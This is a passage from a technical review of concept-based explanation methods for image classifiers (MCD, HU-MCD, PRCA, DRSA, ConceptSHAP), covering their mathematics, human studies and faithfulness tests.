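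Another weakness is that the test leaves a region in the picture when the remainder wins it. At η = 0.5, half of the squared length of w lies in the remainder, so the test may miss a large part of what the classifier uses. This probably made little difference in the paper's example of a police van, where the remainder covered mostly background and was the only part with a negative contribution. But η doesn't limit the remainder's share of the logit. With w = (1, 1) and one concept along (1, 0), η is 0.5 for every image. If φ = (3, 0.1), the remainder contributes 0.1 of a logit of 3.1, and if φ = (0.1, 3), it contributes 3. Reporting r^⊥ over all test images would have shown how much the concepts leave out.

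A steep curve doesn't prove that the concepts are good either. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that the steepest possible decline would come from a single concept covering the whole object, which would give the user no more information than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore look by eye for a curve that falls fast but not all at once. In 2022, they had also warned that the results may depend strongly on the inpainting algorithm, that predictions for heavily damaged images may be unreliable, and that the test doesn't separate the quality of the concepts from that of the ranking.

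*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) goes further and argues that deletion tests in general don't properly measure faithfulness (how well an explanation represents what the model computes). It proposes rebuilding the model's outputs from the concepts with a simple linear model and measuring the error over all classes instead of only the predicted one. It also checks such measures by replacing the concepts with random ones, which should make an explanation less faithful, and reports that earlier measures of this kind fail the check. The 2023 comparison didn't include random subspaces, which would have been an easy control to add.

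### Three networks compared

Vielhaben and colleagues also used MCD to compare an older ResNet-50, ResNet50v2 and a Swin transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets nearby patches exchange information. The scores below were computed with the number of concepts fixed at five, and the accuracies are for the ten classes.

| Network | Size of φ | Accuracy | η with five concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
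| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| ResNet50v2 | 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Swin | 768 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

ResNet50 and ResNet50v2 have the same architecture and differ only in their training. ResNet50v2's training used a loss that allows several labels per image. Even 30 concepts for ResNet50v2 had a lower η than three for ResNet50. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as evidence that ResNet50v2's feature space has a richer structure.

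A low η has another possible explanation. MCD finds directions in which the feature vectors of a class are large, while η measures how much of w lies in those directions. The score can therefore also be low if training gave w large entries in channels that are nearly inactive for the class, which could happen if activity in those channels is evidence against the class. The concepts might then account for most of the logit despite the low η. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the number of concepts needed for η = 0.5 depends heavily on the network. The comparison with PCA used only ResNet50v2, for which MCD needed the most concepts, so the factor of 30 may not hold for the other two networks.

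The visual part of the comparison is harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. It first describes ResNet50's concepts for the beach wagon (car body, windows, roof, wheels and street) as narrower than those of the other two networks, but its summary of the same experiment describes ResNet50 and Swin as having broader concepts and ResNet50v2 as having narrower ones.

### HU-MCD: concepts from image segments

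None of these experiments tested whether the concepts made sense to people outside the research team. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* and found that people struggled to understand the concepts. One reason is that MCD works on a coarse grid, such as the 7 by 7 locations of a ResNet-50, and stretches each map to the size of the image, so the highlighted regions are blurred blocks whose edges don't follow those of any object. Another reason, found in their study, is that the concepts of one class tend to look alike.

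Their method, HU-MCD, keeps MCD's clustering and algebra but replaces the grid with segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-annotated outlines to mark the separate objects and parts in a photograph. The method has four steps.

1. Segment 400 training images of a class as finely as the model allows, and keep every segment that covers at least 1% of its image.
2. Run each segment through the classifier on its own to get one feature vector per segment.
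3. Cluster these vectors with sparse subspace clustering. The number of clusters equals the average number of segments per image.
4. Run PCA in each cluster, as in MCD, and assign each segment of a new image to the concept with the highest activation.

The second step is difficult because the classifier requires a full rectangular image. ACE stretched its segments and filled the space around them with a plain colour, which changes their proportions and gives the network an artificial outline to respond to. HU-MCD instead passes a mask through the network along with the image, and each layer discards the values that depend only on hidden pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues start the masking after the first layer so that a narrow band around each segment stays visible, without which a tyre might lose its shape entirely. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, they shrink the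 mask so that a large piece of background doesn't reveal the outline of the object it surrounds.

Processing segments separately changes what completeness means. In MCD, the relevances at the 49 locations average to the relevances of the whole image, because all 49 feature vectors come from one run of the network. In HU-MCD, the relevances of a segment add up to the logit, minus the bias, that the network gives to that segment alone. These relevances don't generally combine into the logit of the full image, because the layers before the head are non-linear and each run hides all the other segments. One can still split the feature vector of the whole image exactly, but the segment scores that a user sees are not parts of that split.

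The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* lists from 11 clusters for the airliner to 20 for the police van, with η between 0.65 and 0.79. The classifier is a ResNet-50 with weights from the same software library as MCD's ResNet50v2. These η values are higher than MCD's 0.5, as expected with two to four times as many concepts. The supplement doesn't list the concepts' dimensions, so we can't compare the number of directions as we can for MCD and PCA.

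### The human study

Grobrügge and colleagues based their study on one by Zhang and colleagues, in which people matched a highlighted region to one of five candidate concepts. In the new study, participants could pick up to three candidates if they were unsure, or none. They also marked the candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words.

The 41 participants each judged 15 examples, one for each combination of three methods and five classes drawn at random from the ten. Of the 205 judgements per method, 144 were correct matches for HU-MCD's concepts, 88 for ACE's and 64 for MCD's.

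| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognised, with a description of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD was significantly better than both other methods on every measure Grobrügge and colleagues tested. MCD's result is poor in absolute terms, since a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The study also excluded participants who scored below 20%.

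The other rows may explain why. Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts, slightly more than ACE's, but their descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar (0.38) as their descriptions of the same concept (0.41). The subspaces may well differ in feature space, where the angles between them are large, without looking different to a person. This is the best evidence so far on whether the directions in an MCD concept visibly belong together, and it suggests that they don't.

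The study doesn't show that subspaces help. ACE, which gives each concept a single direction but uses segments, beat MCD on correct matches (p = 0.029). HU-MCD uses both subspaces and segments, and its segments come from a much better model than ACE's. The simplest explanation of all three scores is that people find clean outlines easier to match than blocks. Isolating the role of dimension would require keeping HU-MCD's segments and reducing each concept to one direction, which Grobrügge and colleagues didn't test.

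This experiment doesn't include NMF either. In the 2021 study, people matched NMF concepts at about the same rate as they matched HU-MCD's concepts here, although the classes, participants and answering rules differed. Neither result suggests that people find subspaces easier to interpret than NMF's single directions.

### Faithfulness tests of HU-MCD

Grobrügge and colleagues then repeated the deletion test on 500 validation images, 50 from each of the ten classes, and added an insertion test. This test starts with a fully masked image and reveals the most relevant concepts first, so accuracy should rise quickly. They removed or revealed only concepts that occur in at least 75% of the images and, like Vielhaben and colleagues, left out the segments assigned to the remainder.

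Grobrügge and colleagues report the results as curves. HU-MCD did best in the deletion test. In the insertion test, ACE was close to random, and HU-MCD was better than MCD or about equal to it. The masking accounts for part of HU-MCD's advantage. When they replaced it with a plain fill, either at the original scale or after cropping and enlarging each segment, HU-MCD did worse in both tests. The two versions gave similar results, which surprised them, because when a small segment stays at its original scale, most of the network's input is the fill colour.

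The segments may also explain part of the lead over MCD. Both tests plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and removing an object along a tight outline takes fewer pixels than removing it in blocks. A method with the same concepts but better outlines would therefore get a steeper curve, so the curve partly measures segmentation quality.

Individual findings may be more valuable than the average for auditing a classifier. HU-MCD found a concept of human hands for the tailed frog, presumably because people often hold these frogs in photographs. If such a concept has high relevance, the classifier relies on a cue unrelated to the animal, and a user can quickly see this from the example images.

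### Textures, colours and subtypes

Segments have their own limitation, described in *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025). Choi and Lim train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and use the autoencoder's dictionary to look for biases in image datasets. They say HU-MCD finds objects and backgrounds but has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes. It typically returns concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while their dictionary distinguishes commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and separates landing from flying.

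The criticism is plausible because HU-MCD assigns each segment to only one concept, and a colour or texture has no outline separate from the object it belongs to. A striped shirt can count as a shirt or as stripes, but not as both. But Choi and Lim don't compare the two methods in an experiment, and the examples differ in more than method. HU-MCD found 11 concepts for one class of a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary had many times more entries than CLIP's feature vector has dimensions, so its finer concepts are unsurprising.

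Choi and Lim also object that HU-MCD has no formal way to quantify how a concept relates to a class or to a bias in the dataset. Their claim about classes seems too strong, because relevance measures a concept's effect on the class score. But relevance can't show whether a concept is essential to the class or merely common in its photographs, which is what they want to know.

One argument for subspaces is that a single concept can hold several variants. For example, military and commercial aircraft might lie along different directions of one "airplane" subspace. If they do, φˡ contains the distinction, but neither MCD nor HU-MCD shows it. Both methods report the length of φˡ and its product with w, and these values can be the same for two very different aircraft. Examining the directions inside each concept would recover the subtypes but lengthen the explanation, which is another form of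 the trade-off between the number and the dimension of concepts.

### A 2026 application to image and text encoders

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, a set of seminar slides from the Warsaw University of Technology, Puścian (2026) applied the same procedure to SigLIP, a model with separate encoders for images and captions. He clustered 5,000 image patches into six concepts and trained a linear classifier to predict which patches belong to an entity such as a person, an animal or a vehicle. When he removed one concept at a time, he found a single dominant concept for each type of entity.

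Some of the concepts are easy to recognise, such as the three that cover a dog, the ground and a ball in one image. Others show that the classifier has learned something different from what the label suggests. In one photograph labelled "vehicle", the concept with the largest contribution covers the rider's body and not the bicycle. In an image of an excavator, four concepts contribute +132, +129, −89 and −75, with no clear focus on the vehicle. The results for text are weaker, and Puścian sees no pattern in the one caption he comments on.

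The slides wrongly say that MCD assumes mutually orthogonal subspaces, and they compute each contribution by projecting φ onto each concept separately. They also say that the contributions add up exactly to the classifier's score. With separate projections, this requires orthogonal subspaces, and PCA within each cluster doesn't make them orthogonal. Unless another step does, the magnitudes of +132 and −89 are unreliable, even if the maps highlight the right places.

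## Subspaces chosen by their effect on the prediction

PCA, NMF and MCD's clustering find their directions from the feature vectors alone, so a direction along which feature vectors vary a lot can become part of a concept even if the class score doesn't depend on it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) instead chooses subspaces by their relevance to the prediction. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds one subspace with as much relevance as possible, and disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole feature space into several relevant subspaces.

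Both methods also work at earlier layers, where the head is nonlinear and has no single list of class weights. A substitute for these weights has to come from an existing attribution method, and Chormai and colleagues mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron j has activation a_j and a connection of weight w_jk to neuron k in the next layer, the basic rule, LRP-0, is

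R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) R_k,

where z_k is the sum of everything that flows into neuron k, including its bias. Without biases, the shares for each k add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the output. The LRP literature calls this conservation, and it amounts to completeness with a baseline of zero. A bias takes a share of its own, which doesn't reach the layer below.

For example, suppose φ = (3, 1) feeds two ReLU neurons that compute φ₁ + φ₂ = 4 and φ₁ − φ₂ = 2, and the logit is 4 + 3·2 = 10. The two neurons have relevances of 4 and 6. Channel 1 gets ¾ of the 4 and 3/2 of the 6, which makes 12. Channel 2 gets ¼ of the 4 and −½ of the 6, which makes −2, so the total is still 10.

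Another LRP rule, LRP-γ, multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares, so it favours positive contributions. With γ = 1, the two channels get 10.2 and −0.2 instead of 12 and −2. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) therefore treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs justification.

### The virtual layer

To score subspaces, Chormai and colleagues first divide each channel's relevance by its activation. The results, c_j = R_j/φ_j, form the context vector c, with c_j = 0 for inactive channels. In the example, LRP-0 gives c = (12/3, −2/1) = (4, −2). The context vector plays the role of the class weights w, since φ·c is the total relevance of the layer. Unlike w, it differs from image to image, because the head is nonlinear.

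They then insert a virtual layer that rotates φ into concepts and back, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Each concept k has a matrix U_k whose columns are an orthonormal basis of its subspace, and together these matrices form a square orthogonal matrix U. The relevance of a concept is computed in three steps.

1. The virtual layer computes the coordinates h_k = U_kᵀφ of each concept and rebuilds φ as the sum of all U_k h_k. Entry j of φ is therefore the sum over k of (U_k h_k)_j.
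2. LRP-0 gives concept k the share (U_k h_k)_j/φ_j of channel j's relevance, so R_k = Σ_j (U_k h_k)_j R_j/φ_j.
3. Because R_j/φ_j = c_j, this sum is the dot product of U_k h_k and c, which gives

R_k = (U_kᵀφ)·(U_kᵀc).

If the blocks fill the space, the matrices U_kU_kᵀ add up to the identity matrix. The relevances then add up to

Σ_k R_k = φᵀ(Σ_k U_kU_kᵀ)c = φ·c = Σ_j R_j.

In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) divide φ = (3, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1). Their relevances are (2, 2)·(4, −2) = 4 and (1, −1)·(4, −2) = 6, which add up to 10. If c comes from LRP-γ with γ = 1, the relevances are 6.4 and 3.6. Both attributions are complete, but they rank the two concepts in opposite order.

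Chormai and colleagues derive conservation from the orthogonality of U, but conservation doesn't require it. The parts of MCD's oblique split also sum to φ, so their dot products with c add up to the same total. Orthogonality adds a guarantee against spurious negative scores. If c is a positive multiple of φ, then R_k is that multiple of |U_kᵀφ|², which can't be negative. With oblique concepts along (1, 0) and (1, 1), however, φ = (1, 2) splits into (−1, 0) and (2, 2), and c = φ gives relevances of −1 and 6.

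With a nonlinear head, R_k generally isn't the amount by which the logit would fall without the concept. Channel 1 has a relevance of 12 in the example, but setting it to zero lowers the logit only from 10 to 1. (Kůr and colleagues bound the errors that nonlinear heads can cause.)

LRP can continue from each R_k down to the pixels, giving one heatmap per concept, and these heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap at every pixel. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also supply c, although Shapley values need an approximation to fit the formula. With either method, the pixel step uses a further approximation, so the concept heatmaps generally don't add up to the ordinary heatmap at every pixel, even where their overall total is correct.

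### PRCA: one subspace with the most relevance

PRCA looks for a matrix U with d orthonormal columns that

maximises the average of (Uᵀφ)·(Uᵀc).

The average runs over the feature vectors of one class. Since (Uᵀφ)·(Uᵀc) is the trace of Uᵀ(cφᵀ)U, and only the symmetric part of cφᵀ affects this trace, the solution is the set of eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues of

Σ = average of (φcᵀ + cφᵀ).

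The subspace's average relevance is half the sum of those eigenvalues. Ordinary software can compute the eigenvectors without iterative training. If φ replaces c, the matrix becomes twice the average of φφᵀ, and PRCA reduces to uncentred PCA.

For the single vector φ = (3, 1) with c = (4, −2), the best direction bisects the angle between φ and c. Its relevance is 12.07, which is more than the whole layer's 10, so the remainder has a relevance of −2.07. PRCA tends to select subspaces that contain positive evidence and leave negative evidence in the remainder. The two relevances still sum to 10, but the relevance of a PRCA subspace isn't a share of the logit in the everyday sense, because it can exceed the total.

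PRCA is less useful with a linear head. If c is the same vector w for every image, Σ has one positive eigenvalue and at most one negative one; the rest are zero. The eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue lies halfway between the directions of the average feature vector and w. This is close to the useless concept span(w), and adding dimensions to the subspace does not help. PRCA therefore needs c to vary between images, as it does with a nonlinear head.

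### DRSA: several relevant subspaces

DRSA divides all of feature space into K subspaces, and the user chooses K and the dimension of each subspace. It counts only positive relevance, R⁺ = max(0, R), and combines it in two steps.

1. For each subspace k, compute s_k, the square root of the average of (R⁺)² over all feature vectors.
2. Average the square roots of s₁, …, s_K and square the result. DRSA maximises this number.

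The first step rewards subspaces that matter a lot for some images, which can serve as examples of the concept. Relevances of 4 and 0 on two images give s = 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. The second step rewards balance between subspaces. If s₁ and s₂ are both 5, the objective is 5, but if they are 9 and 1, it is 4. Without this step, one subspace could take nearly all the relevance.

This problem has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm starts with a random orthogonal matrix, repeatedly changes it to increase the objective, and restores orthogonality after each step. Chormai and colleagues ran it three times with 5,000 iterations each and kept the best result. This took about 10 minutes for 512 channels and an hour for 1,536. DRSA reduces to a form of independent component analysis, a classic method for separating mixed signals, when c = φ, the activations are standardised and uncorrelated,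 the subspaces are one-dimensional, and the second step uses an ordinary mean square.

### Tests on image classifiers

Chormai and colleagues tested both methods on 50 ImageNet classes, with two versions of VGG-16 and a newer classifier, NFNet-F0. They also used a ResNet18 trained to recognise seven kinds of scene among others. For each class, they collected 10,000 feature vectors from 500 training images.

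This deletion test is like MCD's, but it removes patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead of concept regions, starting with the most relevant patches in a heatmap. The score is the area under the curve of the class's output as patches are removed, so a lower score means that the output falls faster. For PRCA, the heatmap shows only the relevance that passes through a one-dimensional subspace. The "most relevant channel" method keeps only the channel with the highest relevance.

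| Heatmap | VGG-16, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG-16, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole feature space | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.30 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 7.30 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 6.07 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 5.75 | 3.80 |

PRCA gave the best one-dimensional subspace in every case. The NFNet-F0 result gives the clearest support for using relevance, because the main PCA axis did worse than a random direction. Its average relevance was negative, so the direction with the largest activations counted against the class. On ResNet18, PRCA's lead over PCA was much smaller than the error bars. That test used the last convolutional stage, where the head is linear and PRCA has little information to use.

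The PRCA heatmap also beat the full one, but in only two of the six combinations of network and attribution method that Chormai and colleagues tested, both of them VGG-16 with LRP. They suggest that the full heatmap contains inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant pixels.

For DRSA, they divided feature space into four equal subspaces and removed the top patches of all four heatmaps in parallel. They compared DRSA with DSA, the same algorithm with φ in place of c, and with two methods that use labelled concepts. NetDissect assigns each channel to the concept it matches best, and IBD uses the directions of classifiers trained on the concepts.

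| Division | VGG-16, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG-16, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.54 | 3.60 |
| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | – | 3.30 | – |
| IBD | – | – | – | 2.57 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.52 | 2.16 |

DRSA had the lowest score throughout, though DSA tied with it on NFNet-F0. Relevance seems to matter less here than it did for PRCA, probably because the four subspaces together cover the whole space, so no evidence can be lost. Even a random division scored far better than none, so the first row isn't a useful baseline for judging the concepts' quality.

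Heatmaps score better on this test when they mark different places, so it favours concepts such as the four that DRSA found for "basketball" in VGG-16 (the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball), which resemble the SSCCD concepts for the same class. Separating a colour and a texture on the same wing into different subspaces would not improve the score. Chormai and colleagues also didn't test whether people outside their team could recognise the concepts.

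### Watermarks, butterflies and manipulated heatmaps

DRSA's most practical use so far is finding shortcuts, which are accidental cues that a classifier relies on. Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. LRP remains a common tool for finding these cues, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes.

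VGG-16 recognises cartons partly by the Chinese watermarks on many of their photographs. When Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to this class, one of the four subspaces mostly captured the watermark. Its relevance was higher for a random watermarked carton image than for a random unmarked one 90.9% of the time. The best cluster from SpRAy, which groups whole heatmaps, achieved 84.2%. The comparison used only 100 images, 42 of them with a watermark.

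They then put watermarks on a quarter of the images from four classes that VGG-16 tends to confuse with cartons. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark subspace's relevance from the carton logit recovered 3.6 percentage points, while retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8. Subtraction needs no artificial training images, but someone still has to look at the heatmaps and recognise the watermark. The subspace also held other evidence about cartons, so they subtracted only the amount by which its relevance exceeded the average for that class.

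DRSA, applied to images of six kinds of butterfly at an early stage of NFNet-F0, found a white-dot texture that monarchs and admirals share and an orange-and-black pattern specific to monarchs. According to Choi and Lim, methods based on image segments have trouble with such concepts. Earlier layers are worth analysing because colours and textures are often easier to find there than in the last layer.

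PRCA helped counter manipulated explanations. An attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that its heatmap resembles that of an unrelated image while the prediction stays nearly the same. For 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, the part of the manipulated heatmap that passed through the first PRCA direction resembled the original heatmap more than the attacker's target. The target reappeared when more PRCA directions were included.

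### Similar constructions in language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 on language models uses related mathematics. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) computes the cross-covariance between activations from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and the correct answers for 34 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. The leading directions of this matrix form the concept subspace. PRCA's matrix has a similar form but uses the model's own response instead of the correct answer, so PRCA can also reveal what a model relies on when its answer is wrong.

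*DePass* (2025) splits each hidden state into its projection onto a chosen subspace and an orthogonal remainder, then attributes the output to the two parts. PRCA uses the same split, but in DePass the user supplies the subspace, for example from the weights of a linear classifier.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a language model's activations into subspaces without using labels. Several subspaces encode the most recent one or two tokens, but two were hard to explain. In one of these, almost all activations point in a similar direction and differ mainly in length. Activations alone are not enough to determine whether such a direction affects the output, and a context vector would help.

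### The outside attribution method and orthogonality

Vielhaben and colleagues object that the approach restricts concepts by using information from an external attribution method and by requiring orthogonality. MCD needs neither, but its relevances require a linear head.

The dependence on an attribution method is a drawback, as the change from 4 and 6 to 6.4 and 3.6 showed, but it is hard to see an alternative at earlier layers. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest extending MCD to such layers by approximating the rest of the network with a local linear model. The weights of that model would be a context vector. With gradient-times-input, for instance, c is the gradient of the logit. The same is true of active channels in the VGG-16 experiments with LRP, provided that max-pooling layers pass all relevance to the largest input, because γ was zero in every layer above the chosen one. MCD would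 still find its subspaces without c, however, so a poor attribution method would distort only the scores and not the concepts.

Orthogonality has a stronger justification in DRSA than in MCD. When two concepts are nearly parallel, their relevances can be huge and opposite, like the −34 and 42 in the earlier example. DRSA's objective counts only positive relevance, so without a constraint, moving two concepts closer together could raise it without limit. This can't happen with orthogonal subspaces, because no relevance can exceed |φ||c|.

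DRSA won't necessarily fail the way MCD's orthogonal variant does, because it learns all its subspaces together instead of one after another and rewards a balanced division. But it still can't represent two related concepts at their natural angle if that angle is 45°, so it has to assign what they share in some other way.

Neither group compared DRSA with MCD on the same network and layer. At the last layer, MCD is the safer choice because it needs no outside scores and allows any angle between concepts. DRSA has an advantage at earlier layers because its relevances still add up to the layer's total.

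## When the attributions do not sum to the prediction

In MCD and DRSA, the concept subspaces and any remainder together span the feature space, so the relevances cover the whole feature vector. ICE and many other methods keep a small number of concepts and discard the rest, so their scores may not sum to the prediction. A nonlinear head can also make the sum differ from the prediction, even if the concepts capture the whole feature vector. One response is to drop the requirement that the scores sum to the prediction and test how well the classifier works with the concepts alone. Another is to keep the sum and prove a bound on how far it can be from the prediction.

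### Accuracy recovered from the concepts

Ten concepts may each have a high TCAV score and still not be enough, together, to predict the class. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a score, computed in three steps, for how sufficient a set of concepts is.

1. At each location, take the dot product of the feature vector with each concept's direction, set values below a threshold to zero, and scale the resulting list to length one.
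2. Train a small network with 500 hidden units to turn these lists back into feature vectors.
3. Pass the result to the original head, which stays fixed, and measure the accuracy.

The score is

(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

For example, Yeh and colleagues studied a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and found four concepts that together have a score of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the concepts alone give an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 · (0.9 − 0.5), or about 89%.

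The score describes the set of concepts as a whole. Suppose a model answers "yes" if an odd number of m independent concepts are present, and each is present half the time. Someone who knows whether all but one of them are present can still only guess the answer, so any m − 1 of the concepts together score 0, and all m together score 1.

Yeh and colleagues call this a completeness score and even write it as η, but it is neither the axiom nor MCD's η.

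| | What it measures | Data | What a value of 1 means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness axiom | whether the attributions sum to the prediction minus a baseline | one input at a time | not applicable, since the axiom either holds or fails |
| MCD's η | share of the squared length of w in the concepts' span | none beyond the weights and the concepts | the remainder has no effect on the class |
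| Yeh and colleagues' score | share of the accuracy above guessing that the concepts recover | labelled inputs | the concepts predict the labels as accurately as the model does |

The score uses the true labels, so concepts can score 1 without reproducing the model's behaviour. Two classifiers of film reviews that are both 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of the reviews if their mistakes don't overlap. The small network in the second step also learns to predict the labels, so the feature vectors it passes to the head may be ones that the original network would never produce.

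Yeh and colleagues use the score to find concepts as well as to judge them. They train the directions and the small network together for accurate predictions. Two further terms in the training objective keep each direction close to the image patches that match it best and keep different directions apart. They tested the method on artificial images that contained up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which mattered for the labels. Participants looked at example patches for each of five concepts and named the shape the patches had in common. On average, participants recovered all five relevant shapes with the new method, 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. Only eight people, all graduate students who knew some machine learning, tested each method.

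Searching for a high η would lead to span(w), and searching for a high score carries the same risk. With two classes, one direction for positive evidence and one for negative could be enough for a high score, but these directions would only restate the classes. The four film-review concepts come fairly close to this, since two collect negative phrases and the other two collect mostly positive ones.

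### ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, which they compute from the scores of sets of concepts instead of from the prediction. They call the result ConceptSHAP. In the odd-number example, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the last concept is added. Each concept is last in 1/m of the orderings, so each gets 1/m.

ConceptSHAP values add up to the score of the whole set of concepts, so they describe a model's accuracy over many inputs rather than any single prediction. They also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the prediction. Yeh and colleagues checked the film-review concepts by appending five phrases typical of one concept to every test review. The average prediction before the change was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

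| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with added phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Concepts 1 and 4 move the prediction in opposite directions, but both have positive values. Concept 2 has the highest value, although concept 1 moves the prediction almost three times as much. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, which would raise accuracy without changing the average prediction much.

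Yeh and colleagues' four values add up to 0.90, although their own axiom requires a total of 0.97. This may be because they estimate the values by regression. With four concepts there are only 16 subsets, so an exact calculation would have been feasible.

### The reconstructed model

Kůr and colleagues return to the sum itself. They describe a set of k concepts by two functions. The encoder E turns a feature vector φ into k concept representations v₁, …, v_k. Each representation can be a single number, as in PCA, or a vector, as in MCD. The decoder D turns the representations back into a feature vector. If the original head g then makes the prediction, the result is the reconstructed model

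f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))).

ICE, CRAFT, MCD and sparse autoencoders all fit this scheme. TCAV doesn't, because it has no decoder.

Most methods score concepts by changing the representations and observing the effect on g(D(v)). The scores therefore explain f_A, which may make different predictions from f.

How different they can be depends on how strongly the head reacts to a change in its input. Suppose that for some constant L, |g(z) − g(z′)| is never more than L|z − z′|. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the head. Setting z to φ and z′ to the rebuilt vector gives

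|f(x) − f_A(x)| ≤ L · |φ − D(E(φ))|.

If we square both sides, average over inputs and take the square root, we find that the root-mean-square output error is at most L times the root-mean-square reconstruction error.

For a single logit with a linear head, L is the length of w, since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. In the earlier NMF example, w was (2, 1) and NMF replaced φ = (1, 2) with (1.5, 1.5). These two vectors are 0.71 apart and |w| is 2.24, so the error could be at most 1.58. The actual error was 0.5.

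The bound also covers model completeness, which measures how well one can recover the original outputs from the concept representations alone. Kůr and colleagues define the model completeness error as the lowest root-mean-square error that any function of the representations can achieve. The decoder followed by the head is one such function, so this error can't be larger than the output error. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, this error is measured against the model's own outputs instead of the labels.

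The definition is very easy to satisfy because it allows any function. On a finite set of images, even one concept has zero error if its value is different for every image, because a function can map each value to the right output. Measurements of model completeness therefore mean little unless they use images that were not used to fit the function.

The bound gives a reason to minimise reconstruction error, but a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller output error. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA's directions are optimal for a squared-error version of their score, but only under assumptions they call "extremely stringent", including that the head preserves all distances. *FACE* (2025) targets the output directly by adding a penalty to NMF for differences between the predictions from the original and the rebuilt activations. It reports more faithful concepts than earlier methods on three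 image datasets.

### Three attribution rules

Let γ be the decoder followed by the head, so that γ(v) is the reconstructed prediction, and let b = γ(0) be the baseline. Kůr and colleagues consider three ways to score concept i. The second and third come from earlier papers, including work by Fel and colleagues.

| Rule | Score of concept i |
| --- | --- |
| Insertion | γ with only v_i present, minus b |
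| Occlusion | γ(v), minus γ with v_i set to zero |
| Gradient-times-input | slope of γ at v with respect to v_i, times v_i |

The error in the sum has two sources. If s is the sum of the scores,

f(x) − (b + s) = [f(x) − f_A(x)] + [f_A(x) − (b + s)].

The first bracket is the output error. The second is the additivity error, the difference between the reconstructed prediction and the sum of the scores. The typical attribution error is therefore at most the sum of the typical output error and the typical additivity error.

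If the decoder and the head are both affine, meaning linear apart from a constant, then so is γ:

γ(v) = b + a₁·v₁ + … + a_k·v_k.

Insertion gives (b + a_i·v_i) − b = a_i·v_i. Occlusion subtracts from γ(v) the same sum without the term a_i·v_i, so it gives the same score. The slope with respect to v_i is a_i, so gradient-times-input also gives a_i·v_i. The scores and b therefore add up to γ(v), and the additivity error is zero. This holds even if the encoder is nonlinear, as with NMF and sparse autoencoders, because γ doesn't include the encoder. For ICE, a_i·v_i is already the reported contribution, and the whole gap comes from reconstruction.

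MCD's parts, including the remainder, add up to φ, so its output error is zero. With a linear head, its additivity error is also zero. At an earlier layer, the output error would still be zero, but the scores might not sum to the prediction.

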